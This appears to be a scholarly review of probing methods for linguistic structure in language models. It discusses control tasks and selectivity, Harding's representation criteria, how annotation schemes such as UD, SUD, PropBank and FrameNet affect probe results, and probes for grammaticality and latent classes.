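Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn the linguistic task itself instead of detecting what the model has learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the simple example of a probe that could memorize that the vector for *walk* goes with the tag "verb" and score well without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

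To measure a probe's capacity for this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the Penn Treebank's 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If *the* drew "plural noun", every *the* became a plural noun. No rule connects one word's tag to another's, so a probe can do well only by memorising words one at a time. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

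They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. These are the results for part-of-speech tags on the lower of those layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with the large hidden layer learned random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. For dependency trees, the control task gave each word an arbitrary head, which was always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence or always the last. A probe with one hidden layer correctly predicted 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the control heads.

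Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe scored 0.6 points lower on ELMo's upper layer than on the lower one, but was 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the lower layer, which helps a probe to memorise. If so, the lower layer's slightly higher score may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is unlike language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. They also asked why a probe should be bad at memorising, when learning words is largely memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem when its method, which recasts the probing task as a prompt, reached 74.48% on random tags. This made the method look unselective, although the paper's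 other tests suggested otherwise. A random tag depends only on which word it is, and the representation carries that information, yet the usual interpretation credits all success on random tags to the probe.

These objections concern how well control tasks detect memorisation, but even a perfect control task would not detect a badly chosen scheme. Suppose that thousands of different words share each of the four points in the example above. A probe that receives only the point can't distinguish those words, so it gets about 50% on random two-way labels. Its selectivity is then 50 percentage points, whether the real labels are "noun" and "verb" or "singular" and "plural".

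Selectivity also can't decide between two real schemes if their labels have similar frequencies. Accuracy on the control task depends on the probe, the representation and the number and frequency of the labels, so it is about the same for both schemes. The difference in selectivity is therefore about the same as the difference in accuracy on the annotation task, which can't decide between them either.

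An example from Hewitt and Liang shows how the annotation scheme can matter. In *Environmental Systems Co.*, the treebank tags *Systems* as a singular proper noun, but the probe with the large hidden layer often tagged it as plural. They suspect that this probe was strong enough to combine separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and so was less faithful to ELMo. They may be right, but *Systems* is plural in form, and the answer counts as an error only because of how the treebank tags company names.

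The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if it means that the probe did not simply memorise. But high selectivity does not show that the model sorts by the target property, because a rival property could produce the same score.

Newer work designs controls to rule out specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. By the same logic, researchers who want to defend a grammatical scheme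 have to test it against another scheme that a linguist might accept.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe's failure shows only that that kind of probe, with that much training data, did not find those labels. The linear probe that got 75% on words ending in *-s*, for example, failed on a distinction that the vectors fully determine. Baker and colleagues give a biological example. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but a linear decoder can't extract that information until the brain has processed the signals further.

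Hewitt and Liang report similar results for trees. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two words' vectors together through a table of weights, found 89.0% of the heads, and a probe with two hidden layers found 93.9%. They conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about trees, though the stronger probe's low selectivity leaves some doubt about how much of its gain comes from ELMo.

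A linear probe can fail to find a distinction that the model uses, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and might compute it. The probe can also fail because of the labels. If annotators tagged *worth* inconsistently, their labels contain no consistent rule for a probe to recover.

Kulmizev and Nivre note that one positive result, correctly interpreted, is enough to show that a model can learn something, but no number of negative results can show that it can't. For example, in 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg found that a recurrent network (an older type of language model) did poorly on subject–verb agreement after training on plain text. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got positive results in a similar setting.

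A probe's failures are most useful in comparisons. If the same probe, with the same text and the same amount of training, recovers one consistent labelling but not another, then the first is easier to extract from the representations. This is some evidence about format but weaker evidence about salience, because an easily extracted division can still be minor.

### Structure, coding and the research question

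Kulmizev and Nivre also ask researchers to say what they mean by syntax. They distinguish syntactic structure, the abstract hierarchy that constrains how the meanings of words combine, from coding properties, the visible devices that partly express it. English shows that "the dog" is the subject of "the dog chased the cat" by putting it before the verb, while Finnish uses case endings. A probe for English subjects could do fairly well by finding the noun before the verb, in which case its success would reflect a coding property directly and the structure only indirectly.

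Conversely, insensitivity to word order does not show that a model has failed to learn syntax, because it may have learned syntax by other means. English speakers can work out who does what in the scrambled "chases the cats the dog", because only *the dog* agrees with *chases*. One study that Kulmizev and Nivre review trained models on sentences with shuffled words, and a probe still recovered dependency trees from the models' representations with considerable accuracy. This held even for a baseline whose training text kept little more than the frequencies of individual words, so much of a tree can evidently be guessed from the words alone.

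They also separate three research questions: whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to. Probing bears most directly on the first. Showing that a model uses a category doesn't show that it needs it, because the model might manage without it. Glavaš and Vulić trained BERT to parse sentences before training it on language-understanding tasks, and the extra step hardly improved its performance. To conclude that understanding doesn't require syntax, one would also have to show that the model had learned syntax and that this knowledge affected its answers.

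A high average score can also hide failure on the category in question. Kulmizev and Nivre cite parsers that scored respectably overall but got almost none of certain long-distance constructions right. Similarly, a probe could mislabel every instance of a tag that covers 1% of words and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

### Harding's criteria

In machine learning, any internal vector counts as a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for a state that stands for something, plays a part in explaining behaviour and can be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a model's vectors represent a property in this stricter sense:

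- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. A successful probe is enough for Information. For Use, a researcher has to intervene on the vector to reduce the information it carries about the property, while changing everything else as little as possible. The output must then get worse in the way expected from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with *is* at 99% and *are* at 1%. If the intervention removes grammatical number, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch from *is* to *was* would not count, even if it made the output worse.

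Her example for Misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treated *waltzes* as a verb. To test this, the researcher shifts the vector so that probes classify *waltzes* as a noun, and checks whether the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable.

Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use a vector, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. This helps with the disagreement over whether probes should be simple or powerful. Pimentel and colleagues say that someone who wants to know whether information is present should use the best probe available, but imitating what the model could do with the vector requires a probe that resembles the rest of the model. Harding suggests linear probes, and the smallest that succeed, as defensible but provisional choices.

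*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same Information criterion and a related condition on use, but drops Misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Harding's test is still useful for disputed labels. For example, a probe might label *worth* a preposition where the treebank has "adjective". If the model had made a mistake, shifting the vector towards "adjective" should improve its output. If the output does not improve, the disagreement may be only with the treebank's convention.

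None of the three criteria requires salience. They also may not determine which of two closely related schemes the vectors represent. An intervention has to change one property without changing others, and Harding allows that when two properties can't be separated this way, it may be indeterminate which one the vectors represent. This probably applies to UD and SUD trees.

### The case for human labels

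Human labels are useful in probing even if the model does not share them. An annotation scheme is a measuring instrument. Its rules are published, other people can apply them to new text, and anyone can check how often two annotators agree. Researchers can hold the labels fixed and compare layers, models or stages of training. Similarly, a Fahrenheit thermometer has 180 degrees between water's freezing and boiling points, and its readings are accurate even though the water itself is not divided into 180 parts. Used this way, the labels resemble Haspelmath's comparative concepts, which only need to be useful.

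Labels also let researchers compare models with people. Kulmizev and Nivre report experiments in which people processed scrambled sentences much like normal ones as long as the local structure survived. Later work found that language models' performance on scrambled text also depended strongly on how much local structure was left. To test whether people and models respond alike, researchers need a description of the sentences that applies to both, and linguists have already written detailed ones.

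Another argument concerns explanation. People can inspect all of a model's arithmetic, but they learn very little from it about why the model called a sentence ungrammatical. Readers can understand and test an explanation such as "It took *waltzes* for a verb." Harding points out that explanations meant for people often presuppose that the model represents some property. Such explanations have to name that property in words people already know or can learn.

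This defence fully supports claims about decodability. The claim that a linear probe can read UD tags from a given layer requires only that UD's rules are explicit and that annotators follow them consistently.

A successful probe provides much less evidence that the category is salient, meaning that the model mainly sorts words by it. Water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point on a Fahrenheit thermometer, but that number comes from the scale, and the division into 17 tags may likewise come only from Universal Dependencies (UD). Comparing the model with people doesn't settle the question. A probe could separate nouns from verbs in a model that mainly sorted words by grammatical number, and on that test the model would match a person who sorted them by part of speech. People also may not sort words the way the annotators did.

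The argument from explanation requires explanations to be intelligible, but an intelligible explanation can be false. Harding accepts that it could be entirely misleading to say that models represent linguistic properties, although she finds it compelling that current models do. An explanation in human terms might be roughly true if the model divides language roughly as we do. Researchers can test this by intervening on the representations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

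To test for salience, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, train a probe to detect, for instance, whether two words have any dependency relation, and to sort the related pairs into classes. They then compare those classes with UD's. The probe never sees UD's relation labels, so a match is strong evidence that the categories are salient. They don't count a mismatch as an error, since they treat no set of categories as the correct one.

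## What changes when the annotation scheme changes and the text does not?

Researchers can test how much a probing result depends on its annotation scheme by labelling the same sentences under two schemes. They keep the language model and the probe design fixed, train the probe once on each set of labels, and compare the results. Any difference must come from the labels, or from how well they suit that kind of probe. Few texts have the same kind of annotation under several schemes, so such experiments are uncommon.

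### One text, three sets of roles

Kuznetsov and Gurevych believe theirs was the first study to address the question directly. They chose semantic roles because the SemLink project had already mapped PropBank's English annotations to VerbNet and FrameNet. Their English data has about 11,300 sentences with 23,900 labelled participants. A German corpus, SR3de, added 2,800 sentences and 5,500 participants, also labelled under all three schemes. They probed multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on both languages and many others.

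The linear probe receives one vector for the verb and one for a participant, and predicts the participant's role. Its input includes no annotation of the verb's sense. As in edge probing, each vector is a weighted mix of the model's layers, with weights learned in training. But Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned separate weights for the verb and the participant, which let them see whether the probe used different layers for the two words.

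| Scheme | English labels | English accuracy | German labels | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | 10 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | 29 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | 300 | 0.59 |

These are each probe's best scores on development data, so they slightly overstate performance. In English, accuracy falls by only four points while the number of labels grows almost fortyfold. Judged by accuracy alone, all three schemes appear to fit the model about equally well. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to the smaller training set.

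The layer weights differ much more. For the participant, all three probes concentrated on the layers that a probe for dependency relations also used. For the verb, the English PropBank probe used those layers too, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on the lower layers that probes for a word's identity also used. The VerbNet probe used somewhat higher layers than the FrameNet probe, closer to those associated with syntax.

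The labels explain most of this. In "John gave Mary a book", John is Arg0 in PropBank, and he would still be Arg0 if the verb were *sold*. In FrameNet he is a Donor with *gave* and a Seller with *sold*, so a FrameNet probe needs information about the verb to succeed. Because the probe is linear, the verb's vector and the participant's vector each add a separate score to every label. The vector for *gave* can raise Donor, Recipient and Theme above Seller and Buyer, and the vector for *John*, which reflects its position as subject, can then raise Donor above Recipient and Theme. VerbNet's roles also depend on the verb's class, but those classes are based partly on sentence patterns, which is consistent with the VerbNet probe's use of more syntactic layers.

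Kuznetsov and Gurevych infer that the lower layers encode the verb's sense. That may be right, but we can't tell from the weights whether those layers encode the verb's sense or just its identity. A probe that detected only that the verb was *gave* would assign the right frame in most sentences and fail only on rarer uses such as "give to the pressure".

To compare layer use more precisely, they introduced anchor tasks, which are simpler probing tasks that serve as reference points. A probe's layer weights add up to 1, so one can treat them as a probability distribution over layers and measure how far the role probe's distribution P is from an anchor's distribution Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

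D(P‖Q) = Σ P(ℓ) · log(P(ℓ) / Q(ℓ))

Suppose a model had two layers and a role probe weighted them 0.8 and 0.2. Its divergence would be 0.03 from an anchor with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.83 from one with weights 0.2 and 0.8. In both languages, the weights for the verb were generally closest to the anchors for word identity, and the weights for the participant were closest to the anchors for dependency relations and parts of speech. Older role-labelling software similarly determined the verb's sense first and then labelled the participants.

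The English PropBank probe was the exception, since it read the verb from syntactic layers. The German PropBank probe behaved like the FrameNet and VerbNet probes, although its labels were numbered like the English ones. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trace this to the origin of the German labels. These labels began as FrameNet annotations in a corpus called SALSA, and a later project converted them semi-automatically to PropBank's style. The English numbers are meant to be comparable across verbs, whereas the German numbers are consistent only within a frame. Information about a verb's frame would therefore help the probe predict the German labels, even though they don't name the frame. Kuznetsov and Gurevych assumed this explanation and did not test it by relabelling the German text, but it accounts well for the difference between the two PropBank probes.

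Kuznetsov and Gurevych also probed for the 11 semantic proto-role properties, predicting a separate rating for each. On the verb's side, the probes did not clearly rely on some layers more than others. On the participant's side, the probes for some properties followed the same pattern as the ordinary role probes. These were mostly agent-like properties, such as volition (having chosen to take part), which also tend to go with the subject in the original annotations. A probe for volition may therefore succeed partly by detecting subjects, although Kuznetsov and Gurevych note that the match is not strict.

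Multilingual BERT produced the same vectors for a given text in every experiment, so it can't have stored roles in lower layers for FrameNet and in higher ones for PropBank. The probe needed different information to reproduce each set of labels. A statement such as "semantic roles are in the middle layers" is incomplete unless it names the scheme and, for PropBank, the corpus.

### From vectors to a tree

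Changing the scheme can also change the shape of a probe's target. Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* made it possible to test this by turning a tree into numbers that a probe can predict.

Their structural probe mainly targets d(i, j), the number of links between words i and j in the tree. Words at distance 1 are directly linked, so a complete table of distances determines every link, but not which end of a link is the head.

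Vectors have distances too. If the distances between a model's word vectors matched the distances in the tree, we could read the tree off the vectors. But the vectors carry a great deal besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies each one by a matrix B, which can keep the directions that matter for the tree and shrink the rest. The squared distance between two words then becomes

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

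Training looks for the single matrix B that makes these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances, over every pair of words in every training sentence s:

minimise Σₛ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence, and dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating.

The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that squared distance worked considerably better in practice than ordinary distance, and geometry suggests a reason. Take a verb with three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the verb and two links from each of the other dependents. To match these numbers with ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three of them at once. With squared distances, we can give each link a length of 1 and its own direction, at right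 angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them. Any tree of n words fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions this way.

A companion probe supplies the missing direction of each link. It learns another matrix, which we can call C, so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth below the root:

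minimise Σₛ (1/n) Σᵢ | depth(i) − ‖Chᵢ‖² |

A head is always one step shallower than its dependent, so depth shows which end of a link is the head. Hewitt and Manning found that suitable matrices exist for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, combined the two probes' predictions into one directed tree. They made the shallowest word the root and allowed links only from a shallower word to a deeper one. Each link's score is the negative of the predicted distance between the two words, so closer pairs score higher. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. The attachment score is the percentage of words that receive the correct head.

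Universal Dependencies (UD) and its surface-syntactic alternative (SUD) set different targets for "the dog has chased the cat from the room". UD links *chased* to *room*, with *from* as a dependent of *room*, while SUD links *chased* to *from*, with *room* as a dependent of *from*. SUD also makes *has* the root, so *chased* moves down a level.

| Target | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, *chased* to *room* | 1 | 2 |
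| Distance, *chased* to *from* | 2 | 1 |
| Distance, *from* to *room* | 1 | 1 |
| Depth of *chased* | 0 | 1 |
| Depth of *from* | 2 | 2 |
| Depth of *room* | 1 | 3 |

Under either scheme, the three transformed vectors should form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at *room* for UD and at *from* for SUD. Unless the original three vectors lie on a line, some matrix turns them into the UD triangle and another turns them into the SUD triangle. So a single sentence can't be evidence for one scheme over the other. A comparison is informative only because one matrix has to fit thousands of sentences, including ones outside its training data.

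### UD against SUD in 13 languages

Kulmizev and colleagues used UD treebanks for 13 languages and SUD conversions of the same treebanks. They trained the probe on multilingual BERT and on a separate ELMo model for each language, first on each layer and then on a learned average of all layers.

BERT's scores were highest around layers 7 and 8 and reached 79 in some languages, while ELMo's never exceeded 65. Averaged over languages, BERT's scores were higher for UD starting at layer 3. The advantage was 3 points at layer 7 and a statistically significant 4 points with the average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, it was 10 points or more in the best layers.

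Basque, however, fitted SUD better, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference overall. The Turkish result is uncertain, because one passage of the paper gives 52 points under UD and 43 under SUD, which would be a large advantage for UD.

Kulmizev and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the gap between UD and SUD. The first was treebank size, which ranges from 3,664 sentences to 48,814. They cut every treebank to the smallest size and repeated the experiment, and the gap hardly changed. The second was that SUD trees are harder to learn. To check this, they trained full parsers that also adjust BERT's own weights. These parsers scored 89.9 on UD and 89.6 on SUD for finding the correct head. When the relation label also had to be correct, SUD was slightly ahead, at 86.8 against 86.5. Neither difference was significant.

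The best predictor of UD's advantage turned out to be tree height, the number of links from the root to the deepest word.

| Language | Average height in UD | Average height in SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Hindi | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD, clearly |
| Italian | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Finnish | 3.42 | 4.22 | neither clearly |
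| Basque | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |
| Korean | 3.86 | 4.07 | neither clearly |

Across the 13 languages, the increase in tree height from UD to SUD correlated at 0.82 with UD's advantage, statistically accounting for about two thirds of the variation. SUD adds height wherever a preposition or auxiliary comes between two content words. In Japanese, 25% of the words are adpositions (prepositions or postpositions). Basque and Finnish express the same relations mostly with endings, so only 2% of their words are adpositions and their trees change little.

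### A preference of the model or a fit with the probe?

In Kulmizev and colleagues' study, the probe recovered UD trees better than SUD trees from the same BERT vectors for the same sentences. This looks like a preference, the word used in the paper's title, but the parser control makes it hard to read the result as BERT analysing sentences in UD's way. If BERT's vectors were poorly suited to SUD, one might expect a parser that starts from BERT to do worse on SUD as well, and it hardly did. The control is not decisive, because the parser, unlike the probe, can change BERT's weights and doesn't work by matching distances. Either difference could have closed the gap.

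The way the probe is trained may explain why taller trees score worse. In the nine-word example, the words are on average 2.4 links apart under UD and 2.8 under SUD, and the longest path between two words has four links under UD and six under SUD. The training objective counts all 36 pairs of words equally, but the attachment score counts only the eight pairs that are directly linked. When a tree contains many long distances, the matrix may fit them at the expense of the short ones. This would also explain why the schemes tied on sentences of up to ten words and SUD fell behind as sentences grew longer.

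However, the geometry of squared distances does not rule out tall trees, so if BERT's vectors were organised around function words as heads, a SUD probe should have been able to find that. Kulmizev and colleagues also argue that SUD's disadvantage does not come only from prepositions being harder to attach. Under SUD, attaching *from* requires choosing between *chased* and *cat*, while under UD *from* just attaches to the nearby *room*. But UD requires the same choice for *room*, and the UD probe's accuracy on nouns didn't drop correspondingly. They conclude that direct links between content words suit the probe better overall. This is the paper's best evidence for something more than an artefact, although UD's flatter trees could produce the same pattern.

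In *Parallel Trees*, Alzetta, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) attribute the experiment's results mainly to the languages' typology, not to the schemes. The two influences are hard to separate here because Japanese has many postpositions under any scheme, but they add levels to the tree only in a scheme that makes them heads.

The fit between tree shape and probe therefore explains most of the result, and perhaps all of it. A distance-based probe extracts UD trees from BERT somewhat more easily than SUD trees. Since software can convert UD to SUD with almost no loss, the difference can only concern how easily this probe recovers each format, and is no evidence that BERT treats *room* rather than *from* as the head. To show that the advantage comes from the model, researchers would need to find it in a frozen model with a probe that doesn't use distances, such as one that scores possible heads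 directly. As a control, they could test arbitrary trees with the same heights as UD trees to measure how much of the advantage comes from shape alone.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) describes a later probe, DepProbe, which uses one matrix to predict each word's relation to its head and another to predict distances, then builds the tree outwards from the root. DepProbe recovers labelled trees and the direction of the links without a depth probe, but it still depends on distances.

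### Dependencies against phrases

UD and SUD are closely related, so phrase structure, with its nested units, is a more demanding comparison. In the Penn Treebank's style, the example sentence contains seven units of more than one word, including *has chased the cat from the room*, *chased the cat from the room* and *the room*. We can also derive units from a dependency tree by taking each word together with everything below it. UD's tree yields only four of the seven: the whole sentence, *the dog*, *the cat* and *from the room*. SUD's tree yields six, all except *has chased the cat from the room*, so on this sentence its units are closer to those of phrase structure than to UD's.

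*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) compared phrase-structure trees with dependency trees on the whole Penn Treebank and concluded that phrase-structure trees contain much finer hierarchical information. Its linear probe recovered labelled phrases from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with an F1 score of 82.6%. (F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the probe finds.) With random vectors in place of RoBERTa's, the probe still scored 51.4%, so it could reach more than half of its original score without a trained model.

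Earlier studies disagreed about which kind of tree suits a model better. As Alzetta and colleagues recount, Tenney and colleagues' edge probes scored higher on dependency labels than on phrase labels, while a 2020 study by Vilares and colleagues found BERT's and ELMo's vectors particularly effective for phrase-structure parsing. Each study used different texts for the two kinds of tree, so the texts could account for either result. In *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues (2023) treated both kinds of parsing as labelling each word, so the same sort of probe could do both. Using 13 dependency treebanks and 10 phrase-structure treebanks, they found that pretrained vectors don't favour phrase structure over dependencies.

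Alzetta and colleagues removed the difference in text by aligning existing treebanks in 10 languages, so that each sentence had both kinds of tree. They then trained probes to predict four properties of a sentence's structure from BERT's vector for the whole sentence. Neither kind of tree had an overall advantage, as BERT's sensitivity to each varied with the language and the experimental setting.

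Another weakness of probes for whole-sentence properties is that they can rely on sentence length. In *Testing the Effectiveness of the Diagnostic Probing Paradigm on Italian Treebanks*, Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2023) compared how well probes predicted the real values of linguistic features and deliberately altered ones. The probes did better on the real values, but sentence length strongly influenced their predictions. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees under any annotation scheme, so a probe that mostly estimates length could do fairly well under either of two schemes without distinguishing between them.

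### Judgments instead of trees

Probing studies can also avoid choosing between trees by targeting grammaticality, which can be labeled without a tree. English speakers can reject "The key to the cabinets are on the table" without a theory of which words are heads. Two studies from 2026 train probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and both use left-to-right language models instead of BERT.

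In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe without human labels. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. One damaged sentence reads "They had to Krenz do it." The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the vector at each sentence's last token. They tested six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

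They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or collected, and compared them with the probability that each model assigns to the sentence. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes beat probability on the English tests and, without further training, mostly beat it in other languages too. With Gemma-2-9B, for example, the probe trained on English reached 0.83 in Swedish, against 0.66 for probability. Probability did better than the probe on tests where both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible. We would expect this pattern if the probe had found something closer to grammar than to likelihood.

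Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used judgments in training as well. For their first probe, they drew on a collection of about 4,000 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, with the published judgments as labels. They fitted the probe 100 times, each time to a different random sample of 1,600 sentences. The method is about as simple as a probe can be. They average the vectors of the grammatical sentences, average those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtract:

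θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

Once the vectors are centred, the probe classifies a sentence x as grammatical if θ · x is greater than 0. It was tested on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of English sentence pairs, each for one type of grammatical contrast. A probe counted as successful on a set if it outperformed a probe with shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Across 25 models, the share of successes ranged from 13.4% in the smallest to 94.0% in a model with 14 billion parameters.

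Several controls support Li and Kim's reading of θ. The signal was absent just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, such as *likes* in "These dogs likes to jump", and appeared at that word. When they trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast often worked on others, succeeding on 55.9% of grammatical test sets on average, but on only 11.2% of sets that contrasted other properties, such as plausibility or truth.

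Li and Kim go further and call grammaticality "a major organizational dimension" of the models' representations. Their evidence doesn't show this. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, the English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They deliberately used a weak probe and didn't search for the best layer, so the information may well be clearer than this accuracy suggests. But a difference between two averages shows only that a direction exists, and is little evidence of how prominent it is among the other directions in the vectors.

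Probes for grammaticality avoid the dispute over heads, because UD and SUD assign trees to the same sentences and such a probe can't favour either scheme. These probes still depend on linguistic theory, beginning with the idea that grammaticality is a single property that a sentence has or lacks. Linguists infer grammaticality from people's reports of whether a sentence sounds acceptable, which also reflect its plausibility, length and familiarity. The labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" therefore depend on a theory of which contrasts are due to grammar. Li and Kim tried to isolate grammaticality by subtracting from θ the directions for plausibility, truth, ease of imagining and similar properties. The probe's accuracy barely changed, but this control covers only the influences they thought to include.

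Wang and colleagues avoid published judgments in training but assume that random damage makes a sentence ungrammatical rather than merely strange. To check this, they had a language model judge 5,000 pairs, and it classified 93.7% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. The check is useful but slightly circular, because the study is about whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

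The tests also depend on theoretical choices. Bai Li explains in his 2022 thesis that BLiMP's sentences come from templates, which use a theoretical description of some feature of the language to generate sentences with a given structure. Linguists also decided which contrasts to include and how to group them, for example under agreement or movement. Li and Kim acknowledge in a footnote that a model may have no such groups, or may have groups with different boundaries. Their finding that the signal generalises across phenomena therefore depends partly on how researchers divided the phenomena.

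## Which classes of words and relations appear when the method is not given the labels?

Even the probes for grammaticality tested for a property that people had chosen. Researchers can reduce the human contribution further by withholding the labels. An algorithm groups words or relations by their vectors, and the researchers then compare the groups with linguists' categories. A group found this way is a latent category, and if it matches a linguist's category, that is evidence that the linguist's category is salient. But people still decide what to group, how many groups to allow and what to call them, and these decisions can reintroduce their own categories.

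### Hidden classes in a yes-or-no probe

The method that Michael and colleagues use to test for salience, latent subclass learning, gives the probe only yes-or-no questions, such as whether UD links two words, or whether a noun phrase is a name, date, quantity or similar expression. An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes one score. This one computes 32, one for each hidden class, and combines them:

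P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · x))

Here x is the probe's vector for the pair or phrase, wᵢ is the list of weights for hidden class i, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. If S is the sum inside the logarithm, the formula simplifies to S / (1 + S). For example, if there were only two hidden classes, with scores of 2 and −1, S would be 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76 and the probability of "yes" would be 0.89. The first class contributes 95% of S, so the probe assigns the example to that class. Training compares only this probability with the right answer, so it doesn't matter which class contributed most to S.

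The probe could therefore put everything into one class and still answer correctly. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two entropy terms to the quantity that training minimises. If C(x) is the distribution of example x over the N hidden classes, and H is entropy, the terms are

log N − H(average of C(x))

average of H(C(x))

The top term is smallest when the examples as a whole spread evenly over the classes, and the bottom term is smallest when each example clearly belongs to a single class. Minimising the two with equal weights maximises the mutual information between the examples and their classes.

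In a preliminary run on dependencies, neither entropy term worked well alone. UD's relations are about as diverse as 23 equally common classes. By the same measure, the probe used 3.5 classes without the entropy terms. Rewarding only an even spread across classes raised this to 30, but the probe then split each pair's probability among about 12 classes. Rewarding only clear assignments gave just two classes. With both terms, the probe used the equivalent of 15 classes and assigned each pair almost entirely to one.

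### Agreement with the gold labels

Michael and colleagues scored the hidden classes with B-cubed, a measure for comparing two groupings. For each item, precision is the share of items in its hidden class that have the same gold label, and recall is the share of items with its gold label that fall in the same hidden class. F1 combines the averages of the two. For example, if a probe split UD's subjects evenly into two pure classes, those subjects would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A finer division therefore lowers the score even when it never mixes gold labels.

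| Task | Everything in one class | Hidden classes, BERT-large | Probe trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Named entities | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The middle column gives the main results. The columns on either side come from the preliminary run, in which the hidden classes scored 0.22 on dependencies and 0.48 on named entities. The older model ELMo scored 0.29 and 0.50 in the main experiment.

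A probe can recover UD's relation types from BERT when it is trained with the labels, but it falls far short of recovering them when it is trained only to detect whether a relation exists. For dependencies in particular, this is good evidence that the relation types can be decoded from BERT's representations, but poor evidence that they are salient there.

The F1 scores are hard to compare across tasks, however. On semantic roles, BERT's hidden classes scored 0.24 and its context-free word vectors scored 0.26, but a chance-corrected measure showed that the classes from the context-free vectors contained almost no information about roles. Those vectors produced few effective classes, and grouping items together raises F1 when a few labels are very common. The content of the classes is more informative than these averages.

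### Dates, small numbers and finely divided roles

Some hidden classes closely matched named entity types. ELMo's matched the label for people with an F1 of 0.81, and BERT's matched dates with an F1 of 0.70. BERT tended to group people with countries and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to separate because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. For events, laws and languages, both models had F1 scores of 0.03 or less.

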